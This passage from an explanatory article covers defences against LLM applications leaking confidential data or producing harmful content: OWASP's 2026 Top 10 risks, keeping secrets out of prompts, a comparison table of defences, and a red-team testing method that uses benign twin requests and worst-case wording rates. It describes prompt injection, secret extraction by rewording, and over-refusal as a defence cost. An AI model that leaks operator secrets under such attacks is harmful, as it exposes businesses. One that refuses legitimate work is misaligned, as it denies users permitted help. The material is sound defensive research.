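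Rahman and Kim suggest marking a secret when it enters the system and blocking any output derived from it, in whatever form, but they did not build this. It would be hard to do with a language model because every word the model writes can depend on everything in its context. A strict version might block all of the model's output once the secret is in its context.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

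The surest way to stop a model from revealing a secret is to leave the secret out of its context. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, based the risk rankings in the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications partly on evidence from thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said defenders must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls on what these systems can access and do.

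Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a system more permissions or autonomy than it needs). According to Akamai, an internet security company, the 2026 edition widened the category of system prompt leakage into hidden context exposure. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, explains that hidden context includes developers' instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it, to store no credentials or other secrets there, and never to rely on it alone to control who may do what.

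The garden furniture shop could follow this advice by moving the decision about discounts into ordinary software. When a customer offers £110 for the bench, the assistant would pass the offer to a program that stores the supplier's price of £84 and returns only yes or no. The assistant could then put its entire context in a table without revealing the supplier's price. A customer could still find the lowest price the shop will accept by trying different amounts, so the program should also limit the number of offers. That price is not what the shop pays its supplier, though, and a human salesperson would give away the same information.

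This approach is harder to apply to office work. A model can't summarise a meeting without the transcript, and the transcript may contain the secret. Before the model starts writing, software could remove the passages that the reader isn't entitled to see. But if nobody has labelled those passages, a person or program has to recognise them, and the removal is only as reliable as that judgement.

### Why harmful knowledge needs different defences

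Developers can't withhold a synthesis route that the model learned in training by keeping it out of the context, because the knowledge is part of the model in every conversation. An allow-list doesn't help, because the person who asks for the route is the intended recipient of the answer. Separating the planner from the reader doesn't help either, since both components know the chemistry. Developers could try to remove dangerous material from the data before training, but a capable model might still work some of it out from ordinary chemistry.

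Access limits can reduce the damage from harmful actions. An agent without an email account can't send a phishing email, but it can still write one for the user to send. Preventing that requires recognising that the text is harmful, which at present depends on training, instructions or filters, none of which is fully reliable.

| Defence | What it relies on | Main cost | Harmful content | Secrets |
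|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on more tasks | The model recognises harmful material in each task | Refusals of legitimate work | Helps | Untested in these studies |
| Training that judges answers | A judge recognises harmful answers | A written policy and a judge that applies it well | Helps | Only if the judge knows the operator's rules |
| Stricter system prompt | The model applies the rule to each request | May block useful answers | Helps some models | Helps most models, unreliably |
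| Input detector | The request or document looks like an attack | False alarms and extra computing | Needs a detector for harm | Needs a detector for theft |
| Output check in context | The answer and request together look harmful | Access to the model's internals | Helps | Little use for harmless-looking facts |
| Search for the secret's text | The secret keeps its form | False alarms on common words and numbers | No | Stops plain copies |
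| Allow-list of destinations | The operator can list safe recipients | Blocks other legitimate traffic | No | Stops leaks to other addresses |
| Separate planner and reader | The component that reads untrusted text never holds the secret | Fewer tasks that the agent can do | No | Stops theft by hidden instructions |
| Leaving the secret out | The model can work without it | Redesigning the application | No | Complete for that secret |

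Developers can't train a model on each business's secrets, so the operator has to do more of the work of protecting confidential information, but also has stronger tools for it.

### Testing a defence

A useful test has to cover both harmful content and leaks of confidential information, because a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other. It should run each request through the complete application, including its filters and tools, in several forms: a plain question, a summary, a translation, a table, a form with required fields, and a task that can't be completed without the protected material. Each case also needs a matching legitimate request in the same format, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

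| Target | The system should withhold | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Dangerous instructions that the model would have to supply itself | Harmless instructions in the same format |
| Harmful content | Improvements to a harmful text that the user supplied | A bare summary of the same text for a moderator |
| Secrets | A planted price that the customer may not have | The returns policy from the same prompt |
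| Secrets | The planted price, when a customer asks | The same price, when a verified manager asks |

The tester should score the content of each answer, not whether it contains a refusal. For harmful content, the judge needs the user's text as well as the answer, so that it counts only what the model added. For secrets, a program can search for the planted value, but someone should also read a sample of the answers for paraphrases, calculations and partial leaks. For the benign twins, the tester should report how often the system completed the task correctly, because a vague or empty answer is no use to the customer even though it isn't a refusal.

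Every framing needs several wordings. Rahman and Kim argue that the relevant figure for an attacker is the success rate of the best wording, which an average hides. If $P_i$ is the success rate of wording *i*, the tester should report

$$P_{\text{worst}} = \max_i P_i$$

alongside the average. This figure is easy to overestimate from small samples. If five wordings all have a true success rate of 20% and the tester tries each one ten times, there is a 47% chance that at least one will succeed four times or more and appear to have a rate of at least 40%. The tester should therefore choose the worst wording from one set of trials and measure it again in another.

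Six framings with five wordings each make 30 requests. Running each request 20 times for both targets and one benign twin of each takes 2,400 trials per version of the system. A further 300 trials on the worst wording would rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence if none succeeded.

Testers should keep some of their wordings hidden from the people who design the defence. Rahman and Kim's improved text filter stopped every leak in the forms it was written to reverse, but a third of the trials leaked when they tried new forms. Testers should also let an attacker adapt to the system's answers over many attempts, and report how many attempts the first success took.
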